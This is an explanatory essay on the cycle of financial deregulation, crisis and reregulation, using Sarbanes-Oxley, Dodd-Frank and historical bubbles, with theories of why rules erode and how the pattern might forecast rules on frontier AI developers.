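# Forecasting AI Regulation from the Cycle of Boom, Crisis and Reregulation

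## What is the boom, crisis and reregulation cycle?

In the regulatory cycle, governments loosen an industry's rules while it prospers, tighten them after a disaster, and let the new rules weaken once public attention has moved on. Most of the evidence comes from finance. In *Regulatory Cycles*, the International Monetary Fund economist Dagher summarizes a study of ten notorious financial booms and busts since the eighteenth century and reports that deregulation came before every one since 1825. He calls such regulation procyclical because it loosens in a boom and tightens in a bust, amplifying both. The Columbia law professor John Coffee, in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, calls the rise and decline of financial reform after each crisis the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

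In artificial intelligence, the cycle would mainly concern the rules on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Forecasting those rules from the cycle requires a test for each phase, to tell which phase an industry is in.

### The four phases and the evidence for each

In a boom, governments weaken existing rules, supervise less closely or subsidize the activity. Repeals and exemptions are easy to document, while less obvious loosening appears in budgets and staffing. Where Dagher could get reliable data, supervisors' budgets or staff shrank during the boom and jumped after the crisis. Even without a repeal or budget cut, fraud is more likely to go unnoticed when a supervisor's workload grows faster than its resources. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, returned to flat budgets in the 1990s. Complaints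 and inquiries to it doubled in that decade while its enforcement staff grew by 16 percent, according to a government audit quoted in the SEC Historical Society's *The Enforcement Division*.

A crisis is a sudden, large harm that people can trace to the industry. A forecaster has to identify crises by the damage, such as bankruptcies or deaths, and not by the legislation that followed. Otherwise, the claim that crises bring reregulation is true by definition. Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Some large harms never become focusing events because they build up slowly.

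Reregulation is the tightening of statutes, agency rules or enforcement after the crisis. Hearings and speeches are weak evidence of it, and so are bills, since most never become law. A requirement that binds companies, or money that an agency can spend, is better evidence. The tightening should also go beyond changes already under way before the crisis. It often happens in a policy window, a limited period when a politically blocked reform can pass.

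Erosion is the weakening of a rule after adoption, by delay, exemption, lax enforcement, lost budget or repeal. In Coffee's account, agencies first implement the new law hesitantly, then enforce it weakly, and eventually the legislature cuts it back. Erosion distinguishes a cycle from a ratchet, in which each crisis adds rules that stay. Some critics of crisis legislation think it follows the ratchet pattern. Erosion can be good or bad, since an exemption may ruin a useful rule or repair a clumsy one. Coffee grants that reform laws often contain flaws, but thinks the later part of the cycle usually removes them quickly.

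### A worked case: Enron, WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

An auditor is an outside accounting firm that checks a company's accounts. Until 2002, American auditors answered only to state licensing authorities and a system of self-regulation. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, describes that system as lightly enforced, with a part-time oversight board that had existed since 1978 but had little authority and was dominated by audit firms. The boom of the 1990s brought further loosening. In 1995 Congress made it harder for shareholders to sue over securities fraud, and in December 2000 it exempted most off-exchange energy trading, one of Enron's main businesses, from regulation.

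At the start of 2001, Enron was by some measures the fifth-largest company in the United States. By the end of that year it was bankrupt, after news of widespread accounting fraud. In April 2002 the House of Representatives passed a fairly mild reform bill by Michael Oxley, 334 to 90. Senator Paul Sarbanes had a stricter one. On June 25 the telecommunications company WorldCom, which had the same auditor as Enron, disclosed that it had misreported $3.8 billion in expenses. The Senate passed the Sarbanes bill 97 to 0 on July 15. On July 25 both chambers approved a compromise that closely resembled the Senate bill, the House by 423 to 3 (CNN/Money, *Corporate reform bill passed*, 2002) and the Senate by 99 to 0 (Voteview, *107th Congress > Senate > Vote 572*). President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30, 35 days after WorldCom's announcement and about eight months after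 Enron's bankruptcy.

WorldCom turned a strong bill with uncertain prospects into one that almost nobody dared to oppose, but it was probably less decisive than the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform* suggests. In its account, which is plausible, Oxley's bill would probably have become the basis for reform if the scandals had ended with Enron. However, a Senate committee had already backed a new audit board a week before WorldCom's announcement, the stock market was falling, and lawmakers facing November elections wanted a law before their August recess.

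The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation under SEC supervision that inspects and disciplines audit firms. It also banned many kinds of consulting that firms had sold to the companies they audited, and raised the criminal penalties for fraud. The most disputed part was Section 404, which covers internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent theft and error in its accounts. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess those controls every year. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to attest to that assessment, and most of the later weakening applied to this requirement. The SEC describes the history in its proposed rule *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), as does the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, in its report *Sarbanes-Oxley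 Act* (2025).

- **2003 to 2009.** The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with a public float (the market value of shares in outside investors' hands) below $75 million.
- **2007.** The PCAOB replaced its first standard for these audits with a lighter one.
- **2010.** Congress made the small companies' exemption permanent.
- **2012.** The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act exempted most newly public companies for up to five years. The revenue limit was $1 billion and is now $1.235 billion.
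- **2020.** The SEC exempted companies with revenues under $100 million and a public float under $700 million.
- **May 2026.** The SEC proposed to keep the requirement only for companies with a public float of at least $2 billion that have filed public reports for five years.

The law professor George Georgiev (2026) calculated in a comment letter that the last step would exempt about 1,600 companies from the attestation, 58 percent of those that must now obtain it. The step was still a proposal at the end of October 2026.

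Some of these dates fit the cycle badly. Congress granted the 2010 exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act, its major reform after the next financial crisis, so the same statute tightened the rules on banks and loosened an older rule on small companies. The JOBS Act passed during a slow recovery, not a boom. Its supporters argued that compliance costs were keeping small companies off the stock market. Coffee disputed this in *Gone With the Wind* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2013) and called the research behind it hasty. In 2026 the SEC made a case similar to the supporters', citing a fall in the number of reporting companies from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. But Coates told Congress in *Testimony of John C. Coates IV* (2025) that stock market debuts reached their historical peak in 2021, long after Sarbanes-Oxley took effect. Whoever is right, the erosion of these rules did not need a boom. Complaints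 about cost and some years without a scandal of Enron's size seem to have been enough.

It is also unclear how the exemptions affect the quality of accounts. In a GAO sample of 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts, 73 percent of the exempt ones reported ineffective controls, compared with 59 percent of the others. But the sample does not represent all companies, and small firms may have weaker controls whether or not an auditor attests to them.

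### Which parts survived

Coates and Srinivasan concluded in 2014 that the Act and its institutions had survived "almost intact", and much of that is still true. Managers of every public company must still assess internal controls. The limits on consulting changed how audit firms earn their money. Non-audit work fell from almost 51 percent of the fees audit clients paid them in 2002 to about 21 percent in 2005, and stayed near that level through 2012.

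The PCAOB's authority has even grown. The Supreme Court upheld most of its design in 2010 and struck down only a limit on removing its members. In the same year, after Bernard Madoff's fraud, Congress extended the board's oversight to the auditors of brokers. A 2020 law threatened to remove foreign companies from American exchanges if the board could not inspect their auditors, and China admitted the board's inspectors in 2022. In June 2025 a proposal to abolish the board and hand its work to the SEC was dropped from a budget bill, according to the consulting firm Protiviti. The board's rules have still softened. It proposed to rescind some quality-control standards that it had adopted in 2024, including a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside evaluator, as Law360 reported in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In November 2026 the SEC approved an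 amended standard, due to take effect on December 15, according to Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.

How far the audit requirement has eroded depends on whether one counts companies or public float. By the SEC's figures, companies below its size thresholds made up 51.9 percent of all registrants in 2024 but only 1.2 percent of total public float. The SEC uses public float to defend its 2026 proposal, since companies above the $2 billion line hold about 93.5 percent of it. Georgiev rejects this measure because securities law protects the investors in each company, not only those who hold the whole market. He also points out that the five-year condition would exempt GE Vernova, an energy company with a public float of $144 billion, because it separated from General Electric only recently.

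### The instruments, and how hard each is to reverse

Sarbanes-Oxley was a statute, but agencies did much of the deregulation. The United States regulates through at least six instruments, and some are much harder to undo than others.

| Instrument | What it takes to reverse | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A vote of both houses and the president's signature; usually 60 of 100 senators to end debate | Creation of the PCAOB, 2002 |
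| Agency rule | A new proposal, public comment and a final vote, then perhaps a lawsuit | The SEC's exemption of low-revenue companies, 2020 |
| Budget | A smaller appropriation, or none of the growth that the workload calls for | Flat SEC budgets in the 1990s |
| Enforcement | A change of priorities by the agency's leaders, often without any announcement | Fewer investigations or smaller penalties |
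| Executive order | The signature of the current president | Bush's Corporate Fraud Task Force, July 2002 |
| Voluntary agreement | A company's decision to stop complying | The audit profession's self-regulation before 2002 |

Rules can be roughly ordered by how easy they are to reverse. Executive orders are probably the clearest case of easy reversal. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. Statutes are the hardest to repeal, but for the same reason they are hard to pass and update. A witness at a House hearing on Sarbanes-Oxley said that details Congress writes into a statute are likely to go out of date quickly, as Thomson Reuters reported in *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens* (2025). So Congress usually leaves the details to agencies, which can later loosen the law without a repeal.

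Section 404(b) is an example. The exemption Congress gave small companies in 2010 covers every company outside two size classes "as defined by the Commission", so the SEC can narrow the duty by redefining the classes. The SEC did so in 2020 and proposes to do so again. Georgiev doubts that Congress gave the SEC the power to make a change this large, and a court might agree with him.

Funding can also protect a regulator. Congress can put pressure on the SEC through its yearly appropriation, but the PCAOB collects fees from public companies and audit firms, which shelters it from the ordinary budget process. Businesses that profit from a rule can also defend it. Umesh (2026) reports in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* that audit firms stand to lose more than $400 million in fees if the SEC adopts its 2026 plan, and that they are lobbying to keep the money.

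Federal law can pre-empt, or override, the rules of many states at once. *SEC proposes overhaul of securities offering and public company reporting frameworks*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes a companion proposal from 2026 that would override state registration requirements for every offering registered with the SEC. Whether pre-emption loosens regulation overall depends on what federal rule, if any, replaces the state ones.

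### What a forecast has to state

A forecast that regulation will tighten after a crisis is almost impossible to get wrong, because some agency tightens something after any disaster. To be testable, a forecast must say whether regulation will tighten or loosen, when, by how much and for how long. The cycle helps much more with the direction than with the timing, strength or duration.

A forecaster who predicted in December 2001, just after Enron's bankruptcy, that Congress would tighten the rules on auditors would have been right. Anyone who abandoned that prediction in the spring, when the stricter bill was still in committee, would have given up a few months too early. The natural guess about the law's strength was something like Oxley's bill, but the law went a good deal further because a second company collapsed.

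Even in hindsight, there is no single answer to how long the regulation lasted. The audit requirement never took effect for the smallest companies, because the SEC kept postponing it until Congress removed it. It lasted less than ten years for most newly public companies and is still in force for the largest. The PCAOB has lasted 24 years. A forecast of duration must therefore specify the provision, the companies it covers, and how much weakening counts as its end.

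For frontier developers, such a forecast might be that within two years of an AI accident that causes more than $10 billion in damage, Congress will pass a law requiring these companies to submit their models to outside testing, and that five years later the requirement will still apply to at least three-quarters of the companies it first covered.

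## Why would regulation loosen in good times and tighten after a crisis?

Some scholars attribute the regulatory cycle to lobbying by organized firms, others to politicians seeking votes, and others to beliefs about danger that fade during long quiet periods. More than one of these explanations can be right, but they lead to different predictions about when a rule will weaken and which rules will weaken first, so a forecaster needs to know how much weight each deserves.

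### Organized firms and an unorganized public

Coffee builds his explanation on the economist Mancur Olson's book *The Logic of Collective Action*. Olson argued that small, cohesive groups usually beat large ones in politics, even when the large group has more at stake in total. He used the term "latent group" for a large group that shares an interest but isn't organized. Investors, bank depositors and the general public are latent groups.

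Suppose a rule costs ten firms $100 million each and gives 100 million people $20 each. The firms lose $1 billion and the public gains $2 billion, so on a simple count the rule is worth having. Now suppose a $30 million lobbying campaign would probably defeat it. Any one firm would come out ahead even if it paid for the whole campaign. If the ten firms split the bill, each pays $3 million to save $100 million.

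A campaign to defend the rule might cost $50 million, or 50 cents for each person with $20 at stake. But one person's 50 cents is only a hundred-millionth of the budget. If the chance of success rises in proportion to the money raised, contributing raises the donor's expected gain by $20 divided by 100 million, a tiny fraction of a cent. Anyone who does this calculation keeps the 50 cents, and most people never hear of the rule.

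A crisis changes the politics, though it may not change these stakes. People are angry and already paying attention, so telling them about the rule takes little effort or money, and a senator who champions it can win votes. Coffee calls such a person a political entrepreneur, someone who bears the cost of organizing a latent group in return for a political reward. If 2 percent of the 100 million people would now vote on this issue, that is two million votes, and few legislators would give those up to please ten firms. The Senate's 97 to 0 vote for the Sarbanes bill in 2002 is about what one would expect.

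Then attention fades. The rule still costs each firm $100 million, but it no longer sways two million votes. The firms can save as much without a repeal by asking for ten small changes, each of which saves a firm $10 million and costs a person $2. Each change saves a firm enough to justify a large legal bill but is too small to make headlines. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, calls this "death by a thousand cuts" and gives examples from the Dodd-Frank Act. The Business Roundtable, a lobby of chief executives, persuaded a federal court to strike down an SEC rule that would have let shareholders nominate directors. Regulators drafted elaborate rules on bankers' bonuses but had not adopted them when Coffee wrote.

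Coffee thinks that rules against systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others, are the easiest to weaken. Pension funds and unions usually speak for investors, but here they may side with the banks because tighter lending can lead to job losses. The public also doesn't care about the exact size at which a bank should face strict supervision. After Bernard Madoff's fraud, nobody could have proposed repealing mutual fund regulation, but banks could comfortably lobby for a higher size threshold, and in 2018 Congress raised it from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee suggests that the laws of the 1930s may have lasted longer because the crash of 1929 had vivid villains and the reforms targeted them.

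This account explains the erosion of regulation better than it explains why regulation loosens in booms. Firms' advantage over the public is just as large in a flat year as in a boom, so Olson's logic alone predicts loosening whenever the public isn't paying attention. Coffee adds that nearly everyone likes easy money, which gives banks a popular argument for deregulation. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what voters want and would hold even without bank lobbying.

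Coffee and Romano also disagree about what political entrepreneurs do. In Coffee's account, they organize people who could not organize themselves. Romano (2014) is more critical in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*. She argues that legislators who feel they must act fast take ready-made proposals from whichever entrepreneurs have access to them, and leave the rest to agencies. If she is right, much of the later erosion consists of repairs to bad rules. Testing the two views would mean checking whether the provisions that weaken first are the ones that work badly or the ones that cost organized groups the most. Section 404(b) of Sarbanes-Oxley fits both views, since it was costly to business and Coffee himself concedes that it was too expensive for small companies.

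### Politicians who want to look competent

The economists Pooya Almasi, Jihad Dagher and Carlo Prato built a model in 2022 in which voters and politicians produce a regulatory cycle even without lobbyists.

The model has a politician in office, a challenger, bankers, and the public, who keep their savings in the banks. The politician sets a single rule, a cap on the share of assets that banks may put into risky investments, which pay well in normal times and lose money in a recession. Bankers and competent politicians know whether the loss would be moderate or severe, but incompetent politicians and the public don't.

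Voters see the cap but not the true risk or the politician's competence, and they vote before a recession can show whether the cap was right. They prefer competent politicians but also care about issues unrelated to finance. The politician wants to win the election and also cares about the country's welfare.

Bankers always want the loosest cap on risky investments, because they keep the profits and can lose no more than their own capital. The best cap for the country is one that would let a recession use up the banks' capital without touching deposits. Suppose capital is 10 percent of assets. If risky investments would lose 20 percent in a recession, the best cap is 50 percent of assets, because a 20 percent loss on half the assets equals the banks' capital. If they would lose 40 percent, the best cap is 25 percent.

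In a boom the public thinks severe losses are unlikely, with a chance of, say, 10 percent. An incompetent politician, going by public opinion, sets the cap at 50. A competent politician who knows that the losses would be moderate also thinks 50 is best, but if she chose it, voters could not tell her from an incompetent one. So she sets a higher cap, even though a recession would then cost depositors money. That harm looks larger to an incompetent politician, who has to allow for the chance of severe losses. If the cap is high enough, it is no longer worthwhile for him to copy her, and voters can conclude that only someone who knew the risk would have set it there.

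Putting invented numbers into the formulas shows how large the effect can be. In this example, the chance of a recession is 10 percent, risky assets gain 5 percent in normal times, the rest of the economy returns 10 percent, and each dollar of deposits that the banks lose has a cost of two dollars. A reputation for competence is worth as much to the politician as a welfare gain of 0.2 percent of bank assets. The competent politician then sets the cap at about 61 percent. In a recession the banks would lose 12 percent of their assets with capital of only 10 percent, so a crisis would follow even though she had judged the investments correctly.

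After a crisis the public is gloomy and might put the chance of severe losses at 60 percent. An incompetent politician now sets the cap at 25, while a competent one who knows that losses would be severe sets it at about 11, well below what she thinks best. Public opinion alone would have moved the cap from 50 to 25, and the desire to look competent doubles the swing.

The result depends on several assumptions:

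- Voters cannot observe competence directly, but can draw fairly sophisticated conclusions from a rule.
- Politicians care about public welfare as well as office. If office mattered too much to them, incompetent politicians would copy any cap, however extreme, and no choice could prove competence.
- Other issues also weigh with voters, which limits what a reputation for financial competence is worth.
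- The election comes before the results of the policy.

Dagher and colleagues call the weight of those other issues polarization, and they argue that it makes the overshooting worse. Their formulas only partly support this. Competent politicians need some polarization to set themselves apart, but beyond that point more polarization lowers the value of looking competent and shrinks the overshoot.

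The model also implies, oddly, that a competent politician who knows during a strong boom that losses would be severe does not need to exaggerate. She can set the cap at 25, which an incompetent politician would not dare to do, and voters reward her for it. The history that Dagher and colleagues recount does not look much like this. Brooksley Born, who headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission during the boom of the 1990s, proposed to regulate derivatives traded privately, outside exchanges. The administration rushed to protect that market from her agency, and she resigned. Born was an appointee, not a candidate, so her case does not refute the model, but it makes the prediction hard to believe.

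The model's weakest assumption is probably that voters notice bank rules. Coffee's whole account depends on the opposite view, that the public neither follows nor understands them. The model also takes optimism and pessimism as given, so it shows how politicians could amplify a swing in opinion but not why opinion swings.

### Do elections change bank rules?

Müller (2019), in *Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation*, looked for electoral motives in data on 58 countries and 221 elections between 2000 and 2014. Macroprudential rules are meant to protect the financial system as a whole, for instance by making banks hold more capital when lending grows fast. His main measure was an index of changes in sectoral capital buffers, the extra capital banks must hold against particular kinds of loans, such as mortgages. He compared the quarter before each election with other quarters, controlling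 for lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes from quarter to quarter, and 18 measures of the economy and the banks.

On average the index rose by 0.011 a quarter, a slight tightening. In the quarter before an election, the change was lower by 0.020 without the economic controls, by 0.029 with them, and by 0.041 in comparisons of quarters within the same country and year. Even the smallest of these differences cancels the average tightening, though it is only about a ninth of a standard deviation. Regulators mostly held back from tightening and seldom loosened anything outright. There was little sign that they caught up after the vote.

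Several details suggest a political motive. The effect was 0.053 before close elections and close to zero before other elections. It more than doubled when credit was growing unusually fast, which is when these rules are supposed to tighten. It appeared in rules on mortgages and consumer loans, which affect voters directly, and hardly at all in general capital requirements.

Müller also tested whether the banks' influence explained the effect. The effect was no stronger in countries where a few banks dominated the market, where campaign finance rules were weaker, or where more banks had a former politician on the board. He takes this as a sign that politicians were courting voters, but warns that his measures of that influence are rough. The effect also appeared in countries with independent central banks, although that independence seems to keep elections from influencing interest rates.

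Although the data cover 221 elections, the evidence is limited because regulators rarely changed these buffers. There were only 51 changes, and no tightening fell in the quarter before an election. Pre-election quarters make up about 6 percent of the period, so about three of the 51 changes would be expected to fall in them by chance. The absence of tightening is suggestive, but a few different decisions could have changed this result.

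Gáspár, Sandström and colleagues (2025), in *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation – A Replication of Müller (2023)*, reran the published 2023 version of Müller's analysis. They reproduced his numbers exactly, and the main results held up when they changed the method but disappeared when they added more recent years. They too suspect that the original findings rest on very little variation.

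So the election calendar deserves little weight. Even if the original result is right, it shows regulators hesitating for a few quarters, whereas financial rules have sometimes loosened over decades. It also gives little support to the signalling model in particular, because politicians who simply know that voters dislike losing access to mortgages would behave the same way, and because Müller did not test whether governments tighten too much after a crisis.

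### Beliefs about danger

Other explanations start from what people believe about risk. Minsky (1992) argued in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* that long periods of prosperity make an economy fragile. He sorted borrowers into three types by how they expect to repay. Hedge borrowers can pay both interest and principal from their income. Speculative borrowers can pay the interest but must keep renewing the loan. Ponzi borrowers cannot cover even the interest, and depend on new loans or rising prices. After years without trouble, cautious lenders have earned less than bold ones, and borrowing drifts toward the riskier types. Eventually a modest fall in prices or income is enough to start a crisis.

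Minsky wrote about borrowers and lenders, but his reasoning also applies to regulators. If a rule prevents disasters, it gradually becomes hard to see what the rule is for, while its costs remain visible. Officials who relax it a little will usually see nothing bad happen, which makes the next relaxation easier to defend.

In his 2013 book *Law, Bubbles, and Financial Regulation*, the law professor Erik Gerding developed an extension of this kind, which he called the Regulatory Instability Hypothesis. He describes several ways in which a bubble weakens financial law. The most obvious is that policymakers, under pressure to stimulate the market further, repeal rules, grant exemptions, offer subsidies or enforce the law less strictly. They may also decline to apply old rules to new products.

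Gerding also describes ways regulation can loosen without any official changing it. In a bubble, the profit from breaking the law comes at once and the penalty seems far off, so more people break it, and as violations become normal, the social pressure to comply weakens. Gerding calls this compliance rot. Firms also put more effort into finding ways around the rules. Some rules loosen automatically. If a bank's required capital depends on the measured risk of its loans, rising house prices make mortgages look safer, which lowers the requirement and lets the bank lend more under the same regulation. Counting only statutes and repeals would miss all of these changes.

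A simpler version of the idea is that memories of a crash fade. Officials, bankers and voters who lived through one are wary of another, but they eventually retire or die, and their successors know of the crash only from books. As Coffee notes, the American banking and securities laws of the 1930s stood largely untouched until the 1980s. That period is roughly the length of a working life.

Public attention to a problem usually fades much faster than memory of it. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle, using environmental concern as his example. A dramatic event alarms the public and makes people confident that the government can solve the problem. Then they learn that a solution would be expensive and might require sacrifices from many of them. Some get discouraged, others get bored, and attention shifts to a newer problem. Downs thought the agencies and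 programs that governments set up during the alarm usually outlive it.

### Where the accounts disagree

All of these accounts allow for tightening after a crisis, so observing it does little to distinguish them. It is more useful to compare what they imply about quiet years and booms.

| Account | When rules weaken | Which rules weaken most | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organized interests (Olson, Coffee) | Whenever public attention is low, boom or not | Technical rules that cost a few firms a lot and have no organized defender | Heavy lobbying and low attention for years, with no erosion |
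| Competence signalling (Almasi, Dagher and Prato) | When voters are optimistic about the industry | Rules that voters can see and judge | Swings just as large where officials never face voters |
| Instability (Minsky, Gerding) | During booms, often with no change in the law | Rules on debt and lending, and compliance generally | Steady compliance and enforcement through a long boom |
| Fading memory | Decades later, as witnesses retire | Rules against dangers that have not recurred | Fast erosion while most people remember the crisis |
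| Issue-attention cycle (Downs) | Within a few years, once the costs become clear | Plans that no agency or program yet carries out | Attention that stays high for years, or new agencies that rarely survive |

Sarbanes-Oxley fits the lobbying and attention accounts fairly well. Its audit requirement eroded without a boom, which is hard to explain with any theory that ties loosening to booms. Its oversight board survived, as Downs would have expected. Coffee's account can also explain the board's survival, since the large audit firms gain business from strict rules and so have a reason to defend them.

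The rollback of Dodd-Frank is hard to explain by fading memory alone. By 2018, eight years after passing the Act, Congress had already cut back important parts of it, though almost everyone involved remembered the crash. Fading memory may still explain why the erosion of the 1930s laws started so late, but not, by itself, why Dodd-Frank eroded so much faster.

Coffee also compares the United States with the European Union, which as of 2018 had been slower to reform but had undone much less. Theories about memory and mood would predict a similar retreat in both, since European voters and officials lived through the same crisis. Coffee argues that the outcomes differed because no single party can take control of the Union as one can of Congress, so lobbyists cannot win by persuading one leadership. This favours political accounts over psychological ones, but only weakly, because Europe had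 arguably done less in the first place and so had less to undo.

Müller's finding that bank power made no difference is evidence against the lobbying explanation, but it concerns only one kind of rule, in the run-up to elections, and the pre-election effect itself has not held up in later data. Lobbying and the public's short attention probably explain most of the erosion after crises, and optimism is needed to explain why rules loosen so much in booms. The best test of these explanations would be a boom in which the public keeps watching the industry closely. If Coffee is right, the rules should mostly hold, but if Gerding is right, they will weaken anyway, largely through changes that no legislature votes on.

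## How well does the pattern fit the history of financial regulation?

The main evidence for a cycle in finance is Dagher's January 2018 study, which covers cases from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the Spanish housing crash of 2008. Good data on regulation are scarce, so he relied mostly on work by historians, economists and lawyers. For each episode, he looked at whether the government had loosened rules or supervision during the boom, who lost power after the crash, and which reforms followed. His idea of procyclical policy is broader than deregulation because it includes subsidies that fed the boom, such as tax breaks for home buyers.

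### Dagher's ten episodes

Dagher started from a list of ten great bubbles in a standard history by Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber. He dropped the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s as too small to matter, the French Mississippi Bubble as too similar to the South Sea Bubble, and a government debt crisis. He took Ireland, Spain and the United States as separate cases from the list's single entry for the housing booms of the 2000s. He then added the British crisis of 1825 so that Britain, like the United States, would have two successive major crises in the sample.

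| Crisis | Loosening before it | Who lost power | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1720 | Freedom for the South Sea Company to set its own terms for taking over public debt | The chancellor and several other politicians | Punishment of those involved; in 1734, limits on options and short sales |
| Britain, 1825 | Repeal of the Bubble Act | No clear loser | Permission for larger banks outside London |
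| United States, 1929 | Wider lending powers for banks, weaker supervision | Republicans, 1932 | Securities laws, deposit insurance, separation of commercial and investment banking |
| Japan, 1990 | Freer capital markets, fewer supervisors | Liberal Democrats, 1993 | A new supervisor and freer markets, mostly after 1997 |
| Sweden, 1991 | End of ceilings on lending and interest rates | Social Democrats, 1991 | Closer oversight, continued liberalization |
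| South Korea, 1997 | Fewer controls on borrowing by conglomerates | The ruling party, 1997 | Stronger supervision, freer capital markets |
| United States, 2000 | Limits on shareholder lawsuits, flat SEC budget | Nobody | Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
| Ireland, 2008 | "Light-touch" supervision, housing tax breaks | Fianna Fáil, 2011 | Supervision by a more intrusive central bank |
| United States, 2008 | Exemption of private derivatives, pre-emption of state lending laws | Republicans, 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act |
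| Spain, 2008 | Regional control of savings banks and land use | Socialists, 2011 | Transfer of the savings banks' business to commercial banks under the Bank of Spain |

Some of the loosening was flagrant. In Florida in the 1920s, two banker-developers used a senator's influence to open 61 banks by 1925, and examiners who found weak banks could not close them. In 1984, early in Japan's boom, the finance ministry dissolved the division that regulated financial institutions, and the remaining staff could inspect a bank only every two or three years. Other cases fit the pattern less well. In Spain, the key changes were laws of 1985 and 1988 and a court ruling of 1997. If loosening counts even when it comes twenty years before the crash, it would be surprising to find none.

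The staffing figures fit the pattern less neatly in the full study than in Dagher's short summary of it. American financial agencies lost staff from the early 1990s to the mid-2000s and gained many after 2008. But Ireland's central bank increased its spending on staff throughout the country's boom, and in 2003 Ireland created a new financial regulator. Anyone judging by budgets would have concluded that Ireland was tightening regulation, although the new regulator largely trusted banks to police themselves.

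Dagher writes that incumbents lost power after all but one of the crises, but he also finds that the dot-com crash had almost no political effect, which makes two exceptions. Eight out of ten is still a high share, but governments often lose elections without a financial crisis, and he does not compare the two rates. Reregulation can also happen without a change of government, as it did after the dot-com crash, when Sarbanes-Oxley passed under a president who stayed in office.

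Governments have responded to financial crises by loosening rules as well as by tightening them. After the crisis of 1825, Parliament's main measure was an 1826 law that let banks with more than six partners operate more than 65 miles from London. It aimed to strengthen banks by lifting a restriction that had protected the Bank of England's monopoly. South Korea's legislature passed thirteen financial laws eleven days after the presidential election of December 1997, having refused to act on similar bills a month earlier. The laws strengthened supervision and deregulated the capital market. Japan also combined a stricter supervisor with freer markets. These crises discredited the existing arrangements, and where those were a monopoly or a cosy relationship between banks and officials, reform could mean more competition as well as more oversight.

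Sweden fits the pattern least. It did deregulate, abolishing its ceilings on bank lending and interest rates by 1985. Credit boomed, and office prices in Stockholm quadrupled during the decade. When the boom ended, the big banks' loan losses came to about 12 percent of a year's GDP. But Dagher found little evidence that supervision had decayed, that private interests had dictated the deregulation, or that the government had increased housing subsidies to feed the boom. The government and the opposition cooperated to rescue the banks quickly. Sweden then tightened its oversight of them and continued to liberalize.

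Dagher suggests that strong institutions and low corruption protected Sweden. That is plausible, but it is hard to learn much from one country, and his account contains two other explanations. The failed defence of a fixed exchange rate contributed a good deal to the crash, so there was less reason to blame bank deregulation. He also concedes that scholars have written relatively little about the politics of the Swedish boom, so evidence of political meddling may be missing because few people looked for it.

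### The Bubble Act came before the crash

Accounts of the cycle often begin with the Bubble Act, which barred joint-stock companies (those owned by many shareholders) from forming without official permission. The Act received royal assent on June 11, 1720, before South Sea shares crashed, so it was not a response to the crash. The shares had risen from about £120 in January to around £550 in early June, and they were still rising. The fall gathered speed in August, and the company's bank failed in September. In a short article about his study, Dagher attributes the Act to the backlash against the South Sea Bubble, which he misdates to 1725.

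Historians disagree about the purpose of the Bubble Act. The older view is that Parliament wanted to curb speculation. Harris (1994), in *The Bubble Act*, found direct evidence in contemporary sources that the South Sea Company had a hand in the law, and he concluded that it was special-interest legislation. The company's motive would have been to stop rival share offerings from drawing away investors' money. The Act's stated purpose was different. According to Pearson (2023), in *The Bubble Act and the First Corporate Economy*, its opening article cited the failings of marine insurance, and the same statute provided for two new insurance corporations. These accounts are compatible, since a lobby can use a bill that has another, respectable purpose.

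In his full study, Dagher accepts that the company was behind the Act but argues that a century of continued enforcement shows how hostile the crash had made Parliament to finance. However, Paul, Di Liberto and Coffman report in *The Bubble Act*, a 2023 collection of essays, that the Act was considered an "empty letter" in England because courts rarely used it. Paul (2023), in *Introduction*, is also persuaded by Harris's argument that it had little effect on the English economy. Some economic historians think it slowed the industrial revolution by depriving companies of capital, but that is hard to reconcile with how rarely courts used it.

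Parliament's clearest response to the crash was to punish people. It expelled the chancellor of the exchequer and several other members, and confiscated the profits of the company's directors. It did not limit options and short sales until fourteen years later.

The Act's repeal looks like better evidence for the pattern, because Parliament removed its main restrictions in the summer of 1825, a few months before a banking panic. Members of Parliament with stakes in the new companies had fought off an attempt to enforce it more strictly. But if the Act had little practical effect, repealing it cannot have loosened regulation much.

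### Three centuries of securities law

A longer survey supports the link between crashes and new rules somewhat more firmly. In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997), the legal historian Stuart Banner examined English and American securities law since the 1690s and concluded that most major bursts of new regulation came right after crashes. New York passed the first significant American securities law in 1792, after a crash that year, and Congress passed the federal securities acts a few years after the 1929 crash.

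Banner found no similar pattern for new technology. The telegraph and the telephone transformed securities trading, and traders were among the first to use them, but neither plausibly led to a burst of regulation. His explanation is that the English and American public has always suspected speculators of cheating and of wasting talent and money. While prices rise, too many people are making money for that suspicion to become law, and when prices fall, much of the opposition to regulation disappears.

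He lists the years when English securities prices fell in the eighteenth century and the years when Parliament considered new rules. Five of the six price declines between 1720 and the early 1770s coincided with a proposal or came shortly before one. The exception was the longest decline, from 1758 to 1762. Prices were falling in roughly a third of those years, so chance could account for one or two matches but probably not for five.

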